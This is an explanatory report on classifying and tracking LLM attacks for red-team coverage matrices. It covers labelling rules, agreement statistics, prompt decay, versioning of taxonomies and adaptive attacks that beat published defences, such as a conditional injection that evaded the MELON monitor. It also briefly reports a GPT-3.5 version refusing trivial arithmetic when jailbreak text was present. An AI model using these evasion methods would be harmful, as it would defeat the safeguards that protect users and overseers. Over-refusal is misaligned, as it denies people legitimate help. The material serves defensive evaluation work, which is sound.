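In the MLCommons taxonomy, each prompt maps to exactly one leaf. A labeller finds that leaf by working down the tree from the four main branches. Every branching point has a single written criterion, and every leaf has a definition, cues for including or excluding a prompt, and at least one standard example. If a prompt uses several techniques, the labeller classifies it by the dominant one and ignores the topic and the harm.

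Maple and colleagues used this procedure to test the tree against real attacks, and a company could use it for its own columns:

1. Place the attack in the leaf that matches its dominant manipulation.
2. Flag the attack if it fits several leaves, fits none, or makes a leaf too broad.
3. Tighten the definitions and boundary rules, then try again.
4. If that fails, split or merge categories, and write down the criterion behind the change.
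5. Reclassify the whole collection to check that every attack still has exactly one place.

They are also slow to add branches. When an attack fits no existing branch, they look for other attacks that use the same trick, and they keep a new branch only if it helps explain those attacks.

The word "dominant" is the weak point. Maple and colleagues want a prompt's class to depend only on what a labeller can observe in it, but they also describe the class as the main way the unsafe request gets past the model's safeguards. A labeller can see that the detective story contains both a cipher and a fiction, but not which of them got the request through. A tester could find out by testing the cipher and the story separately, but the result might differ between models, and the same prompt would then change columns from one release to another. A fixed tie-break, such as "any encoded request counts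 as encoded text", is arbitrary but gives every labeller the same answer, so it is probably the better choice for a matrix that has to last through several models.

Benchmark developers can reduce the number of decisions by labelling attacks before generating prompts. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks and selected 264 harmful requests. Applying each attack to each request gives roughly 3,200 prompts, so labelling the attacks is much less work than labelling the prompts. This approach is safe only if every prompt uses its intended technique.

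### Search methods and the text they produce

Iyer and colleagues class attacks named after a search algorithm by the text the algorithm produces. Their taxonomy lists Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) as a generation method, but their matrix classes it as a safety bypass by obfuscation, like the string it produces. Separate entries for the algorithm and the string prevent double counting.

The rule can put similar methods in different classes. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, includes 18 attack methods. Iyer and colleagues put ten that search with gradients or evolutionary algorithms under obfuscation. They put Tree of Attacks with Pruning under persuasion because it uses a language model to refine prompts into persuasive or deceptive prose. These methods all search automatically, but a developer would need different training examples to make a model resist each class.

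GCG strings are still hard to classify. Iyer and colleagues define obfuscation as the column for attacks that a perfect decoder would neutralise, but a GCG string has no hidden message to decode, and the harmful request usually appears beside it in plain words. Damianakis and Psounis also class such strings as obfuscation, while Maple and colleagues put them under perturbation. Maple and colleagues also include some search algorithms in their composition family, a category that Damianakis and Psounis place outside their own taxonomy. A labeller can apply any of these schemes consistently, but must know which one is in use.

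A team that generates its own attacks should also label them from the finished text, not from the instructions behind it. If a model writes something other than the technique it was asked for, a label copied from the instructions puts the attack in the wrong column. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) had a language model write a prompt injection for every sub-technique in its taxonomy, then used one procedure to label the injections from every attack method it compared.

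### Harmful text and harmful actions

Rows also need boundary rules. Iyer and colleagues' distinction between writing malware and running it follows a general rule that separates output from execution. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds through harmful text, and a hijacking if it succeeds only when the model does something, such as calling a tool, writing a file or running code.

For the email assistant, drafting a scam letter is output and sending it is execution. An attack meant to get the letter sent belongs under hijacking, even though the assistant also has to write the letter. The labeller may need the log of the assistant's actions as well as the prompt, because the assistant's reply could include a false statement that it sent an email.

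The rule does not determine whether the web page that gets the assistant to send out private emails belongs in the hijacking row or the exfiltration row. A team could give exfiltration priority whenever the attacker's final aim is to get information. It is important to write this rule down before anyone labels the results.

### Attacks that need two mechanisms

An incoming email that tells the assistant to write a threatening letter has to get past both the trust boundary and the assistant's safety training. Iyer and colleagues say that demonstrated attacks of this kind typically include persuasion or obfuscation in the injected text. Filing the attack under indirect injection records that it arrived by email but not how it got past the safety training, and filing it under persuasion does the reverse.

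Such combinations are common. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a taxonomy from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes most jailbreaks as combinations of several distinct techniques, or "primitives". Damianakis and Psounis found that the median attack template in curated datasets uses three techniques from two of their six classes.

An invented example shows how the counting method affects the results. A team makes 100 attempts. Forty use only fictional framing, and 2 succeed. Forty use only encoded text, and 2 succeed. The other 20 use both, and 12 succeed.

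| Way of counting | Fictional framing | Encoded text | Compound attacks | Sum of the columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, with encoding treated as dominant | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | No column | 16 of 100 |
| Multiple labels | 14 of 60 (23%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | No column | 28 of 120 |
| One label, with a compound column | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 100 |

The main reason to give each attempt a single label is that it is then counted only once, so the columns add up to the number of attempts the team made. If the next model allows ten fewer successes, the team can see which columns the ten came from. With multiple labels, one effective compound attack raises two or three columns together, and a manager may think the model has developed several new weaknesses. Adding up the columns would also give 28 successes when there were only 16.

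But a single label can lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. In the first row of the table, encoded text looks like the main weakness, although it rarely works alone. Multiple labels record that the successful attacks also used fiction, so the team can look up the combination and find the 60% success rate. They can also make labelling easier, because the labeller only has to decide whether each technique is present, not which one dominates. Damianakis and Psounis use a language model that cites the words in the prompt behind every label, so a human reviewer can check the label against those words.

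Multiple labels don't help much if the team publishes only the column totals. The second row shows 23% in both columns, so readers can't tell that the problem lies in the combination.

*JailBound* (2026) takes the third approach, with a separate class for "Compositional / Hybrid Attacks". This works well in the example because only one combination is possible. But six attack classes can form 57 different combinations of two or more, and a single compound column would hold all of them. If the success rate in that column doubled, the developer would not be able to tell from it which defence to repair.

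The best compromise is probably to store every label and use a written tie-break rule to choose one primary label for the main table. Each attack then counts once in the totals, and the team can still examine combinations later. Zhang and colleagues' system of primary and secondary tags works much like this. A team that writes its own prompts can also aim for one technique per prompt, as Damianakis and Psounis do in *AutoPI*, which leaves combinations for future work. This separates the classes more cleanly, but in the invented example it would miss the only attacks that work well, so the team would need to test some combinations too.

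### How often labellers agree

Iyer and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assign most of the attacks in their collection to the 507 leaves based on each attack's name and description. They then tested the labels in three ways.

In the first test, two experts reviewed a sample of 200 of the model's classifications that included extra examples from the smaller categories. They judged 184 (92.0%) correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. In 12 of the 16 errors, the model chose the right branch but the wrong leaf. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, at 73.3%, but that category had only 15 examples.

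This design probably makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Reviewers may accept a plausible answer even if they would have chosen another one themselves. They also differ in strictness. When two experts checked the same classifications in the second test, one accepted 92% and the other 72%.

For that second test, the experts labelled 115 attacks without seeing each other's answers. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks and the same matrix cell for 86.1%. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the cell for 89.6%. In 29 of the 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert accepted the model's label and the other wanted a more specific leaf nearby. A written rule about how specific to be might have prevented many of these.

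In the third test, a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified the 200 attacks from the first test using the same instructions.

| Level | Number of classes | Two experts, 115 attacks | Two models, 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 4 | 93.9% (calculated from the disagreements) | 94.5% |
| Cell | 24 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Leaf | 507 | 70.4% | 63.0% |

The two models agreed less often than the experts did on cells and leaves, but the samples were different, and both experts had seen the first model's suggestion. All three tests also used published attacks. A paper usually explains how its attack is supposed to work, but prompts in a company's logs come with no explanation, so they could be harder to label.

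### What kappa adds

Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are few classes or if most attacks belong in one of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two labellers each put 90% of attacks in the first of two columns and 10% in the second, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 86.1% would then give a kappa of only about 0.23.

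Iyer and colleagues' experts agreed with a kappa of 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for leaves. With 507 leaves to choose from, they would very rarely agree by chance, so the leaf-level kappa is almost the same as the raw agreement of 70.4%. Both kappas show real agreement, but the experts still put about three in ten attacks in different leaves.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) had six language models sort prompts into types of cyberattack, such as remote code execution, and reports a kappa of 0.053. It used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, and counted only whether each model agreed with the majority. If most models usually agree with the majority, the agreement expected by chance is high, so kappa can be close to zero. More worryingly, the models' majority label matched individual human labellers only 54.2% to 64.8% of the time, and 71.1%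 on prompts where the two humans agreed.

When a prompt can have several labels, agreement needs a different measure. Jaccard agreement is the number of labels that two labellers both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one labeller marks a prompt as persuasion and obfuscation and another marks only obfuscation, their agreement is 0.5. Jaccard figures are not comparable with kappa, because Jaccard counts partial overlap and does not correct for chance.

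### Disagreement at the column boundaries

The two models in Iyer and colleagues' third test chose different cells for 39 attacks. For 28 of these, they agreed on the row but not the column. The most common confusion was between persuasion and obfuscation, followed by instructional attacks and obfuscation. The human disagreements were more evenly spread, with nine of 16 involving only the column.

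Trends in rows are therefore more reliable than trends in columns. Iyer and colleagues found that the share of distinct attacks classed as safety bypass fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. The labelling models disagreed on the row for only 5.5% of attacks, so a change of labeller is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Labelling changes affect the success rate in each column more than the overall rate. Suppose a persuasion column has 40 successes in 200 attempts and an obfuscation column has 20 in 200. A new labeller moves 20 attempts, including 12 successes, from persuasion to obfuscation. Persuasion falls from 20% to 15.6% and obfuscation rises from 10% to 14.5%, while the overall rate stays at 15%. The company might conclude that its model had become better at resisting persuasion and worse at resisting obfuscation, even though every response was the same.

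Keeping the same labeller and written rules for every round reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the labeller regularly confuses two columns, their success rates will move closer together, and a real improvement in one will look smaller. A provider may also withdraw the language model that a company uses for labelling. Before switching, the company should have the new model relabel a sample of old attempts and recalculate the old success rates. If the rates for persuasion and obfuscation change noticeably, the company can report the two columns together until it has a clearer rule for separating them.

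## Why attack classes last longer than individual prompts

Labelling every attempt by attack class takes work, and careful labellers still disagree fairly often. The main argument for doing it anyway is that classes stay useful for longer than prompts do. It has three steps:

1. Individual prompts stop working, because developers block them or train on them once they become public.
2. Attackers often replace them with new prompts that use the same mechanism.
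3. A record of which classes worked therefore stays informative after the prompts behind it have stopped working.

If this is right, the email company should keep its result of 14 successes in 200 attempts for fictional framing, even after its assistant learns to refuse all 14 stories.

### How quickly prompts stop working

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They combined 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy banned. They also tested a sample of prompts from the smaller groups. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

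| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from the largest groups | Best prompt from those groups | Prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because the questions covered topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model usually answered anyway. The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed in the November version. The model was then less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. It refused to add one and one when the sum came with one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The model seems to have been reacting to the jailbreak text, not to the harm in the question.

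Some attackers on Discord expected prompts to stop working sooner if they were publicized, so they asked each other not to repost them on public sites. One group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. But publication doesn't always stop a prompt from working. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the November version.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of more gradual change. The researchers trained a detector to flag jailbreaks before they reach a model, using one month of data from early 2023, and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

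Both studies describe chatbots from 2023, and the second is partly a simulation. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are random daily draws from 76 prompts on a public website, weighted by users' votes. A prompt that was popular in March could therefore turn up again in December, which probably makes the change look slower than it was.

### Old mechanisms in new prompts

When a prompt fails, attackers can reword it. Shen and colleagues also tested reworded versions of the blocked prompts on the November version of GPT-3.5. Adding typos to 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. Having a language model rewrite the prompts raised it to about 37%, and translating them into Chinese and back raised it to 34.4%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

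None of these changes required a new idea. A prompt that asks the model to play a lawless character still does so when a few words are misspelt. The reworded prompts did not reach June's 67.1%, though, so the update may have weakened the mechanism as well as blocked the wording. Some rewordings may also have made the prompts less effective.

The number of mechanisms among the 1,405 prompts is harder to determine. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups by how many characters separate one text from another. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and those small groups circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. But two prompts can use the same mechanism with hardly any words in common. Prompts in one large group give the model a character without rules, those in another ask for two characters who contradict each other, and those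 in a third set up a fictional world. All three groups would go under fictional framing in the email company's matrix, so 131 is probably too high a count of mechanisms.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) came closer to counting mechanisms. It used GPT-4 to extract tactics from jailbreaks in real chatbot conversations and clustered them. Role play, coded language and fictional characters were among the most common themes, but the largest clusters made up only a small fraction of the attack strategies it found. A matrix with columns for the popular tactics would cover much of what users try but miss many rarer tactics.

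New prompts can also come from combining old techniques, such as those listed in *AI Security Leaderboard*. For example, an attacker might put a request in a structured data format and give the model a persona. Three formats and ten personas produce thirty variants without any new technique. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes its list as incomplete because the range of jailbreaks keeps changing.

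Theory also gives a reason to expect mechanisms to last. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, argues that attacks that look improvised all depend on basic capabilities or on how developers train models. Some exploit a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began, some its ability to follow complicated instructions, and some its ability to apply what it has learned to ciphers and unfamiliar languages. A fourth group changes the model directly, for example through its parameters.

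A developer can quickly block a single cipher prompt, but would not want to remove the model's ability to read unusual text, which all cipher attacks rely on. This explains why the attack class might outlast the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the class will keep working, since a model could stay good at ciphers and still learn to refuse harmful requests written in them. If attack classes depend on capabilities, new capabilities will also bring new classes. For example, tricking a model into sending an email became possible only once models had access to email.

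### Defences that pass fixed tests

If old attack mechanisms still work when reworded, a defence that stops every known prompt should still fail against an attacker who can revise those prompts. Research on adaptive attacks tests this with an attacker who sees how the defended system responds and keeps changing the attack until it works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, often because they had tested the defences on a fixed collection of prompts that had worked against earlier models. One attack used a genetic algorithm in which a language model repeatedly altered the prompts. Another trained a language model to write prompts by rewarding it when they succeeded. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

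The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected subset of the tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

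Nasr and colleagues say that they needed no fundamentally new kind of attack, only existing ideas applied with more care. For three defences that add instructions to the prompt, they saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defence. Against defences that train the model on attack examples, their trained attacker mostly imitated system messages, which Damianakis and Psounis would class as structural spoofing. These are the best signs that a class can outlast a defence, though the comparisons involve the same models with and without a defence, not successive generations.

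*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks, using the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On the small model Qwen3-4B, that rate averaged 21.7% across defences for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a version of Llama, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. None of the strongest defences on the fixed tests had an adaptive success rate above 50%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reported 96% for MetaSecAlign, which was among the defences tested. The models and attacks differed, so an adaptive success rate depends heavily on who is attacking and how hard they try.

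The same paper found that training on attacks gives weak protection when the examples cover too few strategies. Adding a thousand reworded versions of one strategy may not make a model any safer against the others. Developers therefore have reason to count attack classes in training data as well as in tests.

Other researchers can also have trouble getting published attack strings to work. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing the results of an earlier attack that used gibberish text. Handwritten injections in ordinary language succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same models. The researchers then trained their own automated attacker, showing it examples from a pool of 16 handwritten attacks. Attackers that start from old examples are likely to reuse old mechanisms, so tests of this kind may make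 classes look more permanent than they would if attackers started without examples.

*PromptArmor* (2025) offers some evidence that an attack class may also stop working. It describes a defence against prompt injection and tests it with AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and revises them according to how often they succeed. The five best templates still had low success rates against an agent using GPT-4.1. The defence's own developers ran the test, and they used only one search method. But if stronger attackers also failed, the company would have to stop treating its old results for that class as a warning.

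### From 6,366 mentions to 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues made the largest count of attacks by class, using a matrix of four attacker targets and six techniques. Of the 932 papers they collected, 863 mentioned at least one attack on a model in use.

| Stage | Number | What the researchers combined or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of attacks | 6,366 | Nothing yet |
| Distinct attacks | 2,521 | Repeated mentions and different names for the same attack |
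| Distinct attacks with a leaf | 2,360 | 161 entries that they judged not to be attacks or to be out of scope |
| Leaves containing an attack | 401 of 507 | Attacks with a similar mechanism or generation method |
| Cells containing a leaf | 19 of 24 | Leaves with the same target and technique |

The drop from 6,366 to 2,521 comes mostly from papers discussing each other's attacks under different names, so the table does not prove that thousands of attacks are really a couple of dozen. Across 259 papers, the researchers found 29 names for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 11 for AutoDAN, another automated attack.

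Merging names can also cause errors. Iyer and colleagues wrote rules to avoid merging every attack of one kind under a general term such as "gradient-based". They also found different methods with the same name. In five cases, a paper presented an attack as new when an earlier paper had already described it. Those five cases are direct evidence that researchers reinvent old attacks, but they are a tiny part of the collection.

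The evidence for shared mechanisms lies in the step from distinct attacks to leaves. On average, each occupied leaf contains about six attacks, but the 60 catch-all leaves hold ten or more each. These are the six with the most attacks that their papers presented as new:

| Leaf | Distinct attacks | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 126 | 40 |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 57 | 40 |
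| Attack generation by reinforcement learning | 56 | 35 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 67 | 27 |
| Steering a model's internal activity | 30 | 20 |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | 25 | 17 |

Four of the six are generation methods, so the attacks in them need not exploit the same weakness.

Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting these leaves, but say this would not change their main result about benchmarks. They found that three public benchmarks together test six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench tests four cells in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test indirect prompt injection aimed at hijacking the system or stealing information, which accounts for the other two.

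When a leaf is split, the new leaves usually stay in the same cell. The four proposed leaves for altered images would all stay under harmful output and cross-modal attacks, a cell that already counts as tested, so no empty cell would be filled and no benchmark would cover more or fewer cells. The only possible exception among the six is steering a model's internal activity, part of which might belong under service disruption. But that cell already contains seven leaves and no benchmark tests it, so coverage would still be six of 24.

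This makes the 25% figure stable, but only because the figure leaves out everything inside a cell. HarmBench's two methods in the cross-modal cell are adversarial patches and text drawn as an image. After the split, HarmBench would have no method in that cell for images made with diffusion models, but the cell would still count as tested.

### New attacks and the shift to agents

Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, but the figure is only the share of mentions in which a paper presented the attack as its own contribution (1,173 of 6,366). The researchers counted these attacks as novel but still placed them in the closest existing leaf wherever one fitted. After the labelling model had classified the collection, they added only two leaves to the 505 it had used.

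The novelty rate also depends on the denominator. If it is calculated over all mentions, it falls each time a paper discusses an old attack. Of 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) still counted as novel after manual checks. That figure probably overstates the share of new mechanisms, since it includes minor changes to known methods. For example, the 27 attacks counted as novel in the Greedy Coordinate Gradient leaf are unlikely to each use a new mechanism.

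Measured by half-year, the rate fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024, then rose to 20.4% in early 2026. The researchers treat 18% as an apparent rate because their extraction model missed 9 of 85 attacks in a manual check, all of them lesser-known. Missing unfamiliar attacks could make a field look more settled than it is. The researchers argue that the recent rise doesn't fit a steady loss of new attacks and that a paper's main contribution is hard to miss, but they could not rule out this bias.

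Novelty also varies by subject. It was 11.0% for generation methods, 21.9% for jailbreaking, 31.4% for prompt injection and 39.6% for attempts to extract private information. Jailbreak classes are therefore probably more settled than classes for attacks on newer systems that read outside documents and use tools.

The targets of published attacks have also changed. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of distinct attacks aimed at harmful output fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks on each of the four targets grew, so people were still writing jailbreaks. The papers come from a single database, which supplied 42 papers containing attacks for late 2023 and 259 for early 2026. They show what researchers publish, not how often criminals use each attack.

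This is the most serious evidence against relying on a fixed set of classes in a coverage matrix. If a company tested only for harmful output, its matrix would have covered nearly all the attacks in the literature in late 2023, but only about three quarters of those in the literature by early 2026. Its old results could all still be valid, but the matrix would describe the risks less accurately.

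The columns may have needed fewer changes than the rows. If many attacks on agents are familiar manipulations delivered through new channels, as Damianakis and Psounis believe, a column for fake system messages still applies when the message comes from a tool. The company would mainly need to add a row for unauthorised actions.

### Stable classes and broad classes

A column called "misleading text" would cover almost every attack on a language model and never go out of date, but developers would learn very little from it. Useful classes have to keep fitting new attacks while being narrow enough that an attack could fail to fit.

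Iyer and colleagues chose their rows and columns to cover everything in their collection, so the survival of the 24 cells is weak evidence. The leaves are a somewhat better test, because the labelling model could answer that none fitted. The researchers dropped 161 entries, 41 of which came from papers that claimed them as new. Most of these 41 were general terms, attacks on training or other material outside the study. About eight were borderline, and the researchers decided that none required adding a type.

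But they designed the taxonomy using papers up to 2026, so it should fit attacks from 2026. A more convincing test would be to write the definitions using only papers from 2023 and then count how many later attacks fit none of them. Piet and colleagues came closest to this test when they trained a detector on a single month of data. It still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, which was as good as retraining with human labels. This could work only if each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to catch them. However, the data did not include automated or multi-turn attacks, and the retrained detector missed some strings of the kind that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces,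 so a detector that keeps up with gradual change in one family of attacks can still miss attacks from a new family.

Even when an attack fits a class, the class may not predict how well the attack works. Suppose a company tests five variants in each of two columns after a model update. The success rates are 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% in the first column, and 0%, 0%, 2%, 3% and 45% in the second. Both columns average 10%, but only in the first is the average a reasonable estimate of how often a sixth variant would succeed.

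Attacks in the same class can succeed at very different rates. The reworded prompts that Shen and colleagues tried against the November version of GPT-3.5 used the same mechanisms as the blocked ones but succeeded more than three times as often. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs a model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material it has read. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats the material as containing an injection. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time. That attack and a plain order to ignore earlier instructions both belong in a column for instruction manipulation, but MELON could stop the plain order and miss the conditional one.

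A record kept by class is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring current risk. When the email assistant refuses all 14 stories that once worked, the company should have its testers write new ones before it treats fictional framing as solved. The old 7% success rate is a good reason to do so, but it is little help in predicting how often the new stories will succeed.

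## Changing the columns while keeping old results comparable

A team that keeps a coverage matrix for several years will have to change its columns. New products bring new kinds of attack, and labellers find that one column holds two mechanisms or that two columns hold the same one. After such a change, a higher success rate might mean that the model got worse, or only that the column now contains different attacks.

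A column can be stable in its name, its definition, or its mix of tests, but keeping one of these the same does not guarantee that the others stay the same.

### Name, definition and mix

MITRE ATLAS has renamed attack techniques without changing their numbers. In MITRE's data for July 2026, technique AML.T0000 is named "Search Open Technical Databases". In an older copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, it is named "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials". Anyone who stored the number can match the two. But CIRCL at one point removed the number from the name field. A team that matched entries on that field alone would not find the technique in the new data and might conclude that MITRE had dropped it.

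A column can also keep its name while its meaning grows. "Prompt injection" has headed OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications since 2023. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's guide to the latest edition, describes injections that are stored in an assistant's long-term memory and affect every later session that reads it. A team that tested only user messages and web pages in 2023 and added memory in 2026 would have widened its "prompt injection" column without renaming it.

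The mix of tests in a column can change even when the column's name and definition don't, because the definition determines which tests may go in but not how many of each kind. Testers tend to spend more time on attacks that are new or have recently worked, and usually nobody has to approve that, so the mix is the easiest of the three to lose track of.

### When both rates fall and the total rises

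Suppose the email company has a single column called "prompt injection". Against the old model, 80 of 400 tests succeeded. The company then splits the column into direct injection, where the attacker's instruction is in the user's own message, and indirect injection. It also runs 400 tests on the next model.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25 of 250 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | Down 2 points |
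| Indirect | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | Down 6.7 points |
| Both together | 80 of 400 (20%) | 98 of 400 (24.5%) | Up 4.5 points |

The new model did better on both kinds of attack, yet the combined attack success rate rose, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happened because indirect attacks succeed more often and their share of the tests doubled from 37.5% to 75%.

To remove the effect, the company can calculate what the new model's rate would have been with the old mix. It multiplies each new success rate by that attack's share of the old tests:

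0.625 × 8% + 0.375 × 30% = 16.25%.

On the old mix, the rate fell from 20% to 16.25%. The apparent rise of 4.5 points combines a 3.75-point drop from the change of model with an 8.25-point increase from the change of mix.

The company could instead apply the new mix to the old model. The old model's rate would then be 30%, compared with 24.5% for the new one, a fall of 5.5 points. Either choice is defensible, but the company should choose before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the more flattering one.

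The fall is uncertain because there were so few tests. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the reweighted change runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of nearly 2. The rise in the combined rate is therefore no evidence that the model got worse, and the reweighted fall is only weak evidence that it got better.

This depends on knowing which of the 400 old tests were indirect. If the company had saved only "80 of 400", the new model's rate on the old mix could be anything from 8% to 30%, and the old result would be useless for comparison.

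### Adding, splitting, merging and retiring classes

There are four basic ways to change a set of columns, and each does something different to the old results.

| Change | What happens to old results | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a class | Earlier models show "untested", never 0% | A creation date, and a search of old transcripts for attacks that belong in the new class |
| Split a class | Each old attempt moves to one of the new classes | Stored transcripts that someone can relabel, and new identifiers |
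| Merge classes | The team adds up the attempts and the successes | A crosswalk, which maps the old classes to the new one |
| Retire a class | The results stay in the record and testing stops | A retirement date, the reason and any replacement |

Merging columns is the easiest change because it requires only each column's totals. The team has to add the counts rather than average the rates. In the example, averaging 10% and 36.7% gives 23.3%, but the old model's true combined rate was 20%. If some attempts have two labels, the team has to count each of them only once.

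Splitting a class is harder because its total doesn't show how many attempts belong in each new class. A crosswalk can list the classes that an old attempt might now belong to, but someone has to read the transcript to decide which. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, archives the prompts that attackers used as a stable basis for later comparison. A team can use an old prompt to repeat an attack on a new model. To relabel an old result, it may also need the old model's response and a log of its actions, since some classes depend on what the model did.

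Recent changes to MITRE's ATT&CK show how identifiers can cause problems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe splitting the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, Stealth covers attackers who hide among normal activity while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers attackers who disable or alter the tools. SCYTHE, which sells software for imitating attackers, warned customers that every coverage map that mentions Defense Evasion now has to point to one of the two new tactics.

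MITRE reassigned the ID TA0005 from Defense Evasion to Stealth. A chart that tracks TA0005 over time would probably show a drop in April 2026, even if attackers had changed nothing. MITRE's ATLAS data for July still links the ATLAS version of Defense Evasion to TA0005, which now covers only part of that tactic.

In the same release, MITRE revoked technique T1562, Impair Defenses, and merged it and two of its sub-techniques into T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. One of those sub-techniques, T1562.001, already had that name, so the name now covers more than it did. For a coverage matrix, the safer rule is to retire the old number at every split or merge and give each resulting class a new one. A search for an old number will then find only results that fit the old definition.

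MITRE published a machine-readable crosswalk for the change. Positive Technologies notes that some techniques now appear under both new tactics because an attacker's intent isn't always clear. A team that adds up the results for both tactics will count some of them twice.

Definitions need dates as well as numbers. ATLAS gives every entry a creation date and a modification date, but many techniques share the modification date 27 May 2026, probably because of a bulk edit. That date doesn't show whether the meaning of a particular technique changed, so a team should also keep the old wording.

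A report should also record which version of a taxonomy it used. Anthropic did this when it analysed accounts flagged by its safeguards and investigators. It mapped 13,873 actions to ATT&CK version 18, then the current version, and found examples of all 14 tactics. Version 19 has 15 tactics, so without the version number a later reader might think Anthropic had missed one.

A company could reasonably copy ATT&CK's version numbering. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the first part of the number goes up with each main release, and the second with small releases that mostly correct typos and data. MITRE also keeps old versions of the whole site online. The email company could raise the first number whenever a change would move an attempt from one column to another, and the second for any smaller change.

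A coverage matrix should keep retired classes on record, because they may be needed again. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) restore a mobile phone attack technique that last appeared in version 11, nine main versions earlier. Anyone who had erased their results for that technique would have to start again.

### The MLCommons stopping rules

If a team keeps revising its columns, it will never have two rounds to compare, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Maple and colleagues wrote one for the MLCommons taxonomy. After each round of revision, they place every attack in their collection on the tree again. They stop only when five conditions hold:

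- No attack needs a new top-level branch.
- No category needs splitting or merging.
- No two categories describe the same mechanism.
- Every leaf and every major branch has at least one real attack.
- Every attack fits exactly one leaf, without a catch-all category.

They add some conditions that call for judgement. The tree must stay a manageable size, people who test models must understand its distinctions, and it must cover the attacks they currently face. Revision continues until the tree meets every condition.

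A tree that passes all these rules fits the attacks in the collection, which ends in 2025, but it may have no place for an attack invented in 2027. Maple and colleagues have a separate requirement for later attacks. The branches must keep their meaning, and the taxonomy should grow by adding leaves, without moving attacks it has already classified.

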